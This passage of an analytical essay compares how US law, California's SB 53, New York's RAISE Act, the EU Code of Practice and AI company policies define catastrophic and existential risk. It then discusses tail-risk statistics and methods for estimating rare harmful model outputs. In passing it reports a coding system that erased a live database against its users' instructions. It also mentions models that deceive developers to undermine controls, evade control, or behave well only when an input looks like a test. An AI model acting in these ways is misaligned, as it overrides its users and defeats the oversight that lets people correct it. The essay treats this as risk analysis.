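The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in 2022, defines both existential risk and global catastrophic risk without numerical thresholds. Its definitions, in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), describe existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Global catastrophic risk covers events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

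Human extinction is the only permanent outcome that this Act counts as an existential risk, so permanent disempowerment and irreversible collapse do not qualify. The Act puts such a collapse in the same class as a severe pandemic, because both would set civilisation back. An earlier Senate version in the records of U.S. Congress also referred to events that "destroy" human civilisation. That word came closest to distinguishing a collapse without recovery, but the enacted text drops it.

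Willis and colleagues carried out the risk assessment that the Act required and looked beyond its definition of existential risk, listing human disempowerment among the possible consequences of AI. They set out ways to improve response and recovery for the five other hazards they assessed, including nuclear war and asteroid impacts. For AI they entered "not applicable", because they thought the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain.

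State laws are much more precise. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, shows that a catastrophic risk has to pass several tests. It must be foreseeable and material. A frontier model, one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, must contribute materially to the harm. The harm must exceed either 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

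- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

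California chose the figure of 50 late. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York made the same change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares California's law with the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion. The comparison gives California's threshold as 50 deaths, but serious injuries also count, so an incident that killed nobody could meet it.

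In January 2026 the New York State Senate (2026) printed a bill that replaced New York's definition with California's, almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two states still give developers different deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident, normally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

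### The European Code and the companies' own policies

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) instead leaves companies to set the thresholds, and refers to "systemic risk" rather than catastrophe. The code is a voluntary set of commitments that AI companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each company identifies the systemic risks from its model, divides them into tiers, explains what it would do at each tier, and justifies its criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable.

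The Code addresses permanence to some extent. Chin notes that when companies select risks, they consider whether the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse, along with other characteristics such as how fast it would arrive and whether it would cascade. Chin also lists the four kinds of risk that the Code specifically names: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

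The Code sets almost no minimum severity for loss of control. Stix and colleagues quote its definition, which covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They argue that current systems already meet this description. In one case, a coding system erased a company's live database after its users had told it not to change anything. The erasure harmed the company, but it was far less severe than what most people would call a catastrophe.

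Companies also set thresholds in their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, described catastrophic risk in terms of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describe "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions, but give no death toll.

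OpenAI's framework also came close to distinguishing permanent harms from others. To be on its list of closely tracked risks, a harm had to be either immediate or irremediable, so permanence could help a risk qualify but was not required.

Companies revise these policies often, but California's SB 53 now limits how far they can choose their own terms. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at harm to 51 people, so a policy that dealt only with harm to thousands would not satisfy it.

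| Text | Term | Size | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) | Global catastrophe | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion is enough; 10,000 deaths or $10 billion is too little | Not required |
| Forecasting tournament (2022) | Catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | Not required |
| Forecasting tournament (2022) | Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people alive | Likely but not certain |
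| U.S. Code | Global catastrophic risk | "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide | Not required |
| U.S. Code | Existential risk | "human extinction" | Yes, through extinction only |
| SB 53, and New York's law as amended | Catastrophic risk | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident | Not required |
| EU Code (2025) | Systemic risk | No number; companies set tiers | One consideration among several |
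| OpenAI (April 2025) | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Can help a risk qualify for tracking |
| Anthropic (2023) | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not required |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Severe harm | No number | Not required |

None of these texts sets a threshold for permanent disempowerment or treats irreversible collapse as a separate category. Stix and colleagues looked for a numerical definition of existential catastrophe in the literature and found none.

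### What 272 experts meant by catastrophic

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues shows how much a word's meaning depends on the scale used to define it. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. This study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

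The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing goals of their own. They rated severity only for the kinds they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The levels covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
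|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
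| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

In a "business as usual" scenario, with no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (such as a model's own ability to deceive, build weapons or spread copies of itself) and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation averaged 18%, competition between developers 16.6%, and false information 12.8%.

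In a second scenario, governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. They kept all 24 at 5% or above. They thought developers and governments were the most responsible for dealing with the risks, and users and the general public were the most vulnerable to them.

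Level 5 begins far below the end of the world, so readers could easily overestimate the severity of what these results forecast. A million deaths and eight billion both count as level 5, and so does a $100 billion loss, which is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output. The experts were judging harm over five years, so the loss need not come from one event, whereas SB 53 requires a single event. An expert who gave a 15% probability to a catastrophe from fraud may have been thinking of bank losses over a few years.

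Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one area of harm, perhaps financial harm because it is easy to count, and that the examples at each level may not be equally bad. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than one million. Small changes to the examples could move individual risks above or below 10%, a figure they chose only as a convenient reference point.

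The scale's catastrophic level originally began at a loss of $10 billion. Pilot testing showed that this was too low, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level at $10 billion, so a loss between the two, such as $50 billion, has no level.

The other major warning is against adding the risks together. Suppose each of 18 risks had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding them gives 180%, which is impossible. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If either all 18 catastrophes happened or none did, it would be 10%. The study does not establish where between these figures the true chance lies.

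MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that the categories should not be added together because they overlap and the scenarios may interact. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, would plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the two would count one disaster twice.

The percentages are also averages of what the experts believed, not measured frequencies. Anyone with enough experience could volunteer, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34, for environmental harm, to 163. The study is good evidence that many specialists consider very large harm from AI a real possibility within five years. It is very weak evidence about extinction, because nobody can tell how much of any expert's level 5 estimate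 was for extinction and how much was for a large financial loss.

### How much money equals a death?

Several thresholds have one line for people and another for money. Dividing the money by the number of people gives an implied exchange rate.

| Threshold | Calculation | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic level | $100 billion ÷ 1 million deaths | $100,000 per death |
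| Bostrom and Ćirković | $10 trillion ÷ 10 million deaths | $1 million per death |
| New York's first version | $1 billion ÷ 100 deaths | $10 million per death |
| SB 53, and New York's law as amended | $1 billion ÷ 50 people | $20 million per death or serious injury |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Hundreds of billions of dollars ÷ thousands of people | Very roughly $100 million per death or grave injury |

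The highest rate, $100 million per death, is about a thousand times the lowest, $100,000. The organisations chose round numbers and joined them with "or", so that either kind of harm would be enough. None of them claimed that a life is worth that amount of money. But the rate does affect which threshold an event is likely to meet first. At $100,000 per death, an event is more likely to qualify through financial damage, and at $100 million, through deaths.

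American government agencies value preventing one death at around $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, 50 deaths equal $650 million, so California's two thresholds are reasonably well matched. A million deaths equal $13 trillion, which is 130 times the financial threshold in the Delphi study. The American figure would be too high for much of the world, but even at a tenth of it, a million deaths would equal 13 times that threshold.

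The dollar value per death also changes within the Delphi scale. The substantial level pairs 1 casualty with $1 million and 99 casualties with $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty in both cases. The severe level runs from about 100 deaths to a million, a ten-thousandfold increase, but its financial range grows only a hundredfold, so the value falls to $10,000 per death at the top. The catastrophic level would have to begin at a loss of $1 trillion to return to $1 million per death.

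Stix and colleagues graph possible disasters by their harm in dollars. They set the top of the scale, where human extinction lies, at $550 trillion, a boundary they describe as illustrative. That is about $69,000 for each of the eight billion people alive, with nothing added for anyone who would have lived later. Money is a poor measure of extinction, which would leave nobody to bear the cost or pay for repairs.

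Thresholds joined by "or" can exclude an incident that most people would think more serious than one they include. Under California's definition, an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would not qualify, because each harm falls below its threshold, but one that killed nobody and destroyed $1.1 billion of property would.

### Three test cases

Real and imagined disasters show what these thresholds cover and leave out. To apply the AI laws to these disasters, we have to suppose that AI played a part.

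The first case is COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021, and the world economy lost trillions of dollars. The pandemic was plainly recoverable, but it was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's figures. It fell far short of the forecasting tournament's threshold, because the deaths amounted to about 0.2% of humanity.

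Fifteen million deaths is 300,000 times the threshold in California's SB 53, but the number of deaths alone doesn't determine whether the law covers an event. If terrorists had made the virus as a weapon with expert help from a frontier model, it would count. If the model had instead helped well-meaning scientists and the virus had escaped from their laboratory, SB 53 would probably not cover the deaths, because there might have been no weapon, no crime and no evasion of control.

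The second case is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion. A loss of that size is severe but not catastrophic in the Delphi study, and it is below Bostrom and Ćirković's lower figure.

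Even if a frontier model had written and released the faulty update by itself, the outage would probably fail two of the tests in California's SB 53. The loss is more than five times the law's financial threshold, but it might not be a kind of loss the law counts. SB 53 counts damage to property or loss of it, and an airline that cancels flights for two days loses income while its aircraft remain undamaged. The earlier draft referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which might have covered lost income more easily. An honest mistake is also neither a cyberattack nor a crime.

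In the third case, governments gradually hand their decisions to AI systems until elections no longer change anything. The result is permanent disempowerment, even though nobody dies or loses property.

| Threshold | COVID-19 | Software outage | Loss of self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković's figures | Yes | No | No |
| Forecasting tournament | No | No | No |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Global catastrophic | No | Perhaps global catastrophic, but not existential |
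| SB 53, and New York's law as amended | Only if the AI's conduct fits the list | Probably not | No |
| EU Code | Yes, if the risk came from a model | Possibly | Probably, if the risk came from a model |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Yes | No | No |
| Delphi study | Catastrophic | Severe | Catastrophic |
| Is the loss permanent? | No | No | Yes |

Most of the thresholds don't cover the only one of the three losses that is permanent. SB 53 doesn't cover it because it involves no casualties, no property damage and no single incident. The law would also explicitly exclude the loss if the federal government caused it by lawful means.

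The EU Code does better because it sets no numerical threshold. Its stated objectives include protecting democracy and the rule of law, and irreversibility is one of the characteristics that companies consider. But the Code deals with risks that stem from a particular company's model. If thousands of offices each used a slightly different system, every company could reasonably conclude that its own product was not the cause.

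The Delphi scale covers the case best, because its column for democratic norms explicitly rates authoritarian lock-in as catastrophic, the highest level. An authoritarian takeover is rated severe, and the word "lock-in" suggests that the difference is partly one of permanence. However, the scale does not treat permanence consistently, since its column for environmental damage rates the extinction of species and irreversible damage to habitats as only severe.

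### Why lawmakers set the bar low

A law needs a threshold that a court or an agency can apply. People can count casualties and estimate damage soon after an incident, but it may take centuries to learn whether a civilisation will recover. After human extinction, there would be no court to punish anyone. A legal duty meant to prevent the worst outcomes therefore has to apply to smaller events that happen first.

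SB 53's low threshold is also easier to justify because the duties it triggers are modest. A developer that recognises a catastrophic risk doesn't have to stop work, but it does have to assess the risk, publish a summary of its findings, and describe how it manages such risks. It would be strange to require this only for threats to a tenth of humanity. The low threshold also covers every larger disaster of the listed kinds, including an engineered pandemic that kills billions.

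SB 53 also requires developers to report some incidents that fall below its own threshold. They must report a model that deceives them in order to undermine their controls, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. This may be the law's most useful provision for someone worried about permanent loss of control, since such deception could be an early sign of it.

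One complaint about the low bar is that it stretches the word "catastrophic" too far. A single airliner crash often kills more than 50 people but does not threaten civilisation. If the same word covers both a crash and extinction, a company can truthfully report that it has reduced its catastrophic risks when it has only made small attacks harder. The public may also grow used to the word and ignore it.

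The rule about single incidents is a more serious weakness. A thousand separate incidents that each killed 40 people would cause 40,000 deaths without meeting the definition. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses, describes harm that builds up in this way, and so does gradual disempowerment. The rule is practical because it is hard to hold one developer responsible for a trend, but a regulator who watched only for single incidents could miss both kinds of harm.

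Inflation also reduces the real value of a threshold set as a fixed sum of money. Stix and colleagues calculated that a $1 billion threshold the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 was equivalent to about $1.4 billion in current money. California's $1 billion threshold will lose value in the same way. SB 53 requires a state agency to review some of its definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "catastrophic risk". In New York, the responsible office can recommend changes to any part of the law in an annual report that begins in 2028.

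### Why philosophers set it high

Philosophers such as Bostrom, Ord and Greaves ask instead which losses matter most when people can't prevent them all. Disasters that kill more than 50 people happen many times a year, so a threshold at that level would do little to set priorities. Requiring permanent loss limits the category to the few events that nobody could ever make up for. If those events are much worse than the rest, as Parfit argued of human extinction compared with the death of 99% of people, then grouping them with recoverable disasters hides the most important difference.

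One drawback of this approach is that nobody can learn from experience. Companies can investigate an accident that injures 60 people, compare it with others and see whether their precautions work. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, or at most very few times, and an estimate of its probability is almost impossible to check. A regulator who waited for evidence at that level would have nothing to act on. People can study only smaller incidents, which are in some respects a poor guide to large ones.

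A high threshold can also make enormous harms look minor. The objection that Bostrom's label "endurable risks" plays down mass suffering is stronger when a threshold has legal consequences. A company that had to prevent only permanent losses could say that a pandemic that killed 100 million people was outside its responsibilities. Nobody proposes such a law, but this is why a definition that works for comparing risks in philosophy would be a bad rule for AI developers.

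The American Act's existential category contains only extinction, so an official who took it as a list of the worst possible outcomes would leave out irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Congress could have listed each of these by name. That would have avoided the phrase "permanent loss of potential", which, as defenders of the Act's wording could rightly say, is less clear than "extinction" and invites endless argument about what humanity's potential is.

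Lawmakers can set both a low threshold for reports and investigations and stricter duties for harm that would be hard to reverse, whatever its size. European rules already contain a small example of this. Companies have two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure but five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

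Even this small step shows how hard it is to write permanence into a rule. Two days after a power station fails, its engineers may not know whether they can repair it. An irreversible disruption of one power station is also far less severe than a collapse that no country can recover from. A workable rule would probably have to be based on the means of recovery, such as whether spare parts, trained staff and independent backups still exist, because officials can check those long before anyone knows whether recovery will succeed.

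## What it means to call an outcome a tail event

The word "tail" describes where an outcome lies among all the outcomes that might happen, while severity thresholds measure how bad it is. An outcome that passes every severity threshold can therefore still be the one a forecaster expects. People who call extinction, permanent disempowerment or irreversible collapse a "tail risk" from AI may mean any of three things, and they often shift between these meanings.

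People who call an outcome a tail event may mean that it is extremely severe. Extinction is a tail event in this sense whatever its probability, because it comes at or near the end of any ranking by harm. Or they may mean that the outcome is improbable, or that harm from AI follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are common enough to dominate averages.

An outcome can be among the worst possible, improbable, or part of a heavy-tailed distribution without being all three. If an operation kills 60% of patients, death is the worst possible result and also the most likely one. A royal flush in poker is extremely improbable but harmless. Book sales are heavy-tailed, since a few bestsellers account for a large share of all copies sold, but very high sales are not a bad outcome. So someone can agree that extinction is the worst thing AI could cause without agreeing that it is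 unlikely.

A tail event, in the strict sense, must lie at the extreme of the range of outcomes and away from the central forecast. The forecaster doesn't expect it to happen, but its probability might be one in a million or one in ten.

### Choosing the centre

The central forecast is the outcome a forecaster expects, and there are several ways to pick it. The mode is the single most likely outcome. The median is the value that the result is equally likely to fall above or below. The mean is the average of all the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The median is also called the 50th percentile, and other percentiles are defined in the same way, so there is a 95% chance that the result falls at or below the 95th percentile.

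British official forecasters don't agree on which to use. In the Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, an article about the forecasts of its Monetary Policy Committee, the "central projection" for inflation is the mode. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances, aims for the median, according to the OBR's *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts?*

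The choice between mode, median and mean matters when a distribution is lopsided. The Bank illustrates this with an inflation forecast whose mode is 2.10%, median 2.42% and mean 2.50%. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected that the mode understates average inflation in such cases. The Bank's article also gives the example of a bet that wins £10 if a weighted coin lands heads, which it does two thirds of the time, and loses £10 if it lands tails. The most likely result of one toss is a £10 gain, but the average gain is £3.33. (The article gives £6.67, which leaves out the losses.) In the same way, the most likely future can look much better than the average one.

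### A hundred futures

If we rank 100 equally likely futures from least to most harmful, the median falls between the 50th and the 51st. Some of the worst futures end in permanent catastrophe, meaning extinction, permanent disempowerment or irreversible collapse.

| Futures that end in permanent catastrophe | Places in the ranking | Median future | Position of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96th to 100th | No catastrophe | Only the worst part of the range |
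| 30 | 71st to 100th | No catastrophe | A large minority of the range |
| 60 | 41st to 100th | Catastrophe | The central forecast |

With five catastrophes, the forecaster expects a tolerable outcome, and permanent catastrophe is a tail event. With 60, permanent catastrophe is the central forecast rather than a tail risk, although the very worst of the 60 might still be tail events.

The answer is less clear if 30 of the 100 futures contain a permanent catastrophe. The median future doesn't contain one, but suppose the other 70 consist of 25 in which people prosper, 25 much like today and 20 with a disaster from which people recover. Permanent catastrophe is then the most likely of the four outcomes, so it would be the central forecast by the Bank's convention (the mode) but not by the OBR's (the median). If the forecaster grouped the other 70 as "no permanent catastrophe", that would become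 the mode. The median is the safer choice here because it doesn't depend on how the futures are grouped.

A forecaster who expects catastrophe need not expect extinction. If the 60 catastrophes were 15 collapses, 25 cases of disempowerment and 20 extinctions, none of the three outcomes would have close to an even chance. If the forecaster ranked collapse as the least bad of them, the median future would be a collapse, even though collapse would be the least likely of the three.

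A few catastrophic futures can dominate the average harm even when the median future is ordinary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of 100 equally likely futures each involve 1 unit of harm and the other five each involve 1,000. The average harm is about 51 units, although no single future involves close to that amount, and the five catastrophes account for 98% of the total.

### Why 10% is not negligible

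If ten of the 100 futures end in permanent catastrophe, they are the worst tenth of the range. Economic forecasters routinely call that the tail because they want to watch it. They use a method called Growth-at-Risk to estimate how badly an economy might do in an unusually bad year, typically by looking at the 5th or 10th percentile of possible growth (Iseringhausen, 2026, *Assessing macro-financial risks*). The European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, makes such estimates for all 21 countries that use the euro.

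An outcome with a 10% chance is in the tail because something better happens nine times out of ten. Whether that chance is negligible depends on how bad the outcome is. Hardly anyone would fly if one flight in ten crashed, even though a safe landing would still be the most likely outcome.

An outcome can also be worse than expected without being in the tail. Iseringhausen found that after war broke out in the Middle East in February 2026, even the most pessimistic forecasts of euro-area growth stayed outside the worst 5% of the range estimated before the war. Whether an outcome is in the tail depends on when the forecast was made, so the same person can put catastrophe in the tail one year and near the centre two years later.

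### Whose median?

Surveys of AI researchers often report a median risk estimate of 5%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,321 researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median is the middle researcher's answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. It is easy to misread as the middle outcome, but the researchers didn't rank outcomes.

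Five hypothetical respondents who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% have a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Four of them think a catastrophe is unlikely, and the fifth thinks it is more likely than not. The median would still be 5% if the fifth had answered 99%.

Averaging the respondents' probabilities gives a distribution of outcomes for the group as a whole, though weighting every respondent equally is a choice. *Navigating tail risks* (Andersen, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the European Systemic Risk Board does this for economic growth. About 30 forecasters each divide their probability among a set of possible growth rates, and analysts average the probabilities for each rate. For the five respondents, this method gives a 16.2% probability of catastrophe, so the middle outcome in the group's distribution is not a catastrophe.

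The median probabilities that a survey reports for different outcomes don't necessarily form a single probability distribution. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites an earlier survey in which the median probability was 20% for an extremely good outcome of advanced AI, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one. Each median may come from a different respondent, so the medians need not add up to 100%.

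### Forecasts with an "if"

An outcome can be likely under some condition but unlikely overall. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that companies build superintelligence by some date, a 60% chance of permanent catastrophe if they do, and a 2% chance if they don't. Catastrophe is the median outcome if companies build superintelligence, but its overall probability is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 19.4%, so the median future contains no catastrophe.

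Suppose that AI advances quickly and the forecaster raises their estimate of the chance of superintelligence from 30% to 90%. The overall probability of catastrophe rises to 54.2%, and catastrophe becomes the central forecast, although the forecaster has learned nothing about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Two people who disagree about whether catastrophe is a tail event may therefore disagree only about how soon superintelligence will arrive.

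The Bank of England deals with this by publishing its forecasts under stated assumptions, one version with constant interest rates and another with rates that follow market expectations. Surveys about AI are often less explicit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the researchers' survey, with "unimpeded" added in brackets. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. An estimate that assumes unimpeded AI advances leaves out the chance that somebody impedes them. But the audience had also chosen to attend, picked from bands instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers, so the effect of the added word is unknown.

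### Heavy tails

People's heights have a thin tail: nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult. The sizes of wars, earthquakes and epidemics are very different. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, describes them with a simple power law:

P(S > s) = k × s⁻ᵃ

This gives the chance that a disaster in a short period has a severity S greater than s. The constant k sets how common disasters are overall, and the power a sets how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. If a is 1, disasters ten times as large are a tenth as frequent, so large and small ones do about equal harm in the long run. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* finds roughly this pattern, with catastrophes that kill 1% of humanity happening about twice a century and those that kill 10% about once in five centuries.

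When the power-law exponent a is below 1, the largest disasters cause most of the harm. Hanson cites an estimate of 0.41 for deaths in wars. At that value, a war ten times as deadly is about 39% as frequent, so expected deaths nearly quadruple with each tenfold increase in size. The estimate for terrorist attacks was 1.4, so small attacks account for more of the expected deaths than large ones.

Catastrophe can be improbable even when the tail is heavy, because a tiny k makes disasters of every size rare. But a heavy tail makes a long run of small disasters a poor guide to the average, because a single event can outweigh all of them. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) collects data on 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, while the mean was 4.9 million, about 64 times as high.

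### Extinction as an endpoint

A power law has no upper limit, but an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb found that fitting a power law directly to epidemic death tolls implies an infinite average, which is therefore impossible. They also point out that the recorded death tolls stop at around 150 million, so we can't tell from them whether the tail ends at the world's population or goes on forever.

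Their solution comes from Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*. They stretch the scale mathematically so that the upper limit moves to infinity, fit the tail there, and convert the result back. This raised the estimated average death toll for the epidemics from 4.9 million to about 7 million. The method is a sensible way to handle a known limit, but it still assumes that the fitted shape continues far beyond the largest recorded event.

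Even the recorded part of the curve is disputed. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution could fit them equally well. A log-normal distribution is also heavy-tailed, but its average is finite and it makes the most extreme events less likely. A power law fit the 21 largest epidemics adequately, but the log-normal did significantly better once the smaller ones were included.

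The answers differ much more when someone extrapolates a fitted distribution to extinction. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fitted various distributions to the record of war deaths and got annual extinction probabilities ranging from astronomically low to about 5%, a figure its author considers much too high.

Hanson shows that the difficulty remains even if everyone accepts the same power law. If people hardly differ in their ability to survive, the chance of a disaster that kills everyone is about 1 in 1,000 per year. If they differ greatly, because some are remote or well supplied, a disaster of the same severity kills only half of them, and it takes a far stronger one to kill the rest. The annual chance of killing everyone then falls below 1 in 3 million. We can't tell from data which assumption is right, because no recorded event has killed most of humanity.

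A record of past disasters could never include human extinction, because nobody would be left to keep it. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, distinguishes extinction from other disasters using a standard formula that adds up people's wellbeing over time. The formula multiplies each period's wellbeing by 1 while humanity survives and by 0 afterwards. A war or recession leaves the multiplier at 1. Leigh adds that nobody can specify the probabilities of extinction risks in the way that insurers do for the risks they cover.

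Permanent disempowerment fits the curve even less well, because the curve measures deaths and disempowerment could happen without any. There is also no series of past AI catastrophes, of any size, to extrapolate from. Past wars and epidemics may be useful evidence about those that AI helps to cause, but not about an AI takeover.

### Perrier's threshold model

One response to the lack of data is to derive the tail from theory. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) represents an AI system's condition as a single number, which might measure how misaligned the system is. A second number, the control parameter, varies at random. Perrier leaves open what this parameter represents, but it could be the computing power used in training, how independently the system acts, or the strength of attacks on its safeguards.

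Below a critical threshold, the system returns to a safe state after any small disturbance, like a ball in a bowl. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one. The loss is zero below the threshold and depends on the size of the jump above it. Perrier's main result is that for very large losses y,

P(loss > y) = P(control parameter ≥ threshold + η(y))

where η(y) is a margin that shrinks to zero as y grows. So the chance of an extreme loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold at all. If that chance were 3%, the chance of disaster would be about 3%, and the way to reduce it would be to keep the control parameter well away from the threshold.

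This conclusion depends on the assumption that even the slightest crossing of the threshold produces an enormous jump. In Perrier's worked example, a standard form called a fold, the jump instead starts from zero and grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. If the loss is proportional to the jump, a loss ten times as large requires going 100 times as far past the threshold. Extreme losses are then common only if the control parameter often goes far past the threshold, so the heavy tail has to come from an assumption about the parameter, not from the threshold itself.

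If every crossing led to extinction, the model would have just two outcomes, no loss and total loss. Its result would then follow almost automatically, and a heavy-tailed curve would add little. Perrier describes the work as a toy model and uses no data. To apply it, someone would have to find a real control parameter, locate its threshold and estimate how often systems cross it.

### Rare inputs to a neural network

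AI researchers also use "tail risk" in a narrower, at least partly measurable sense. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines it as the probability that a model behaves catastrophically on an input drawn from a specified range. For example, an engineering assistant might give safe advice for almost every project description but suggest something hugely destructive for a few rare ones.

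Developers usually search for such inputs and retrain the model on the ones they find. The Center argues that this isn't enough, because the dangerous inputs may be too rare to find, users may search harder than the testers did, and a capable model might behave well whenever an input looks like a test. The Center would like to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour from the model's internal structure, without having to find an example. If such behaviour required 20 independent features to be active at once, and each was active one time in 100, the probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that ordinary sampling can't measure probabilities this small, because it would almost always find zero cases whether the true probability was 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

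Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study rare outputs instead of rare inputs. They create a deliberately unsafe version of a model, which produces harmful answers more often, and then correct mathematically for the difference. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly. They also show why small probabilities matter. If a model answers a million queries a day, and each has a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, it will produce about one harmful answer a day on average. The chance of at least one within a week is above 99.9%, so a harmful answer can be a tail event for each query but almost certain for the company that runs the model.

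Extrapolation is again a problem at the smallest probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a related method to leading commercial models, but claims accuracy only in the range that direct sampling can check. Most of the harmful answers in this kind of research are also far less serious than an existential catastrophe, and gradual disempowerment might not involve any single output that a test would flag.

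## Unlikely or expected: the arguments on each side

There have been no AI catastrophes to extrapolate from, so people rely mainly on argument to judge whether extinction, permanent disempowerment or irreversible collapse is a tail risk. People who consider these outcomes unlikely think many separate things would have to go wrong first. Others expect catastrophe if companies build superintelligence with present methods, unless someone finds a way to make it safe.

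### Six premises and 5%

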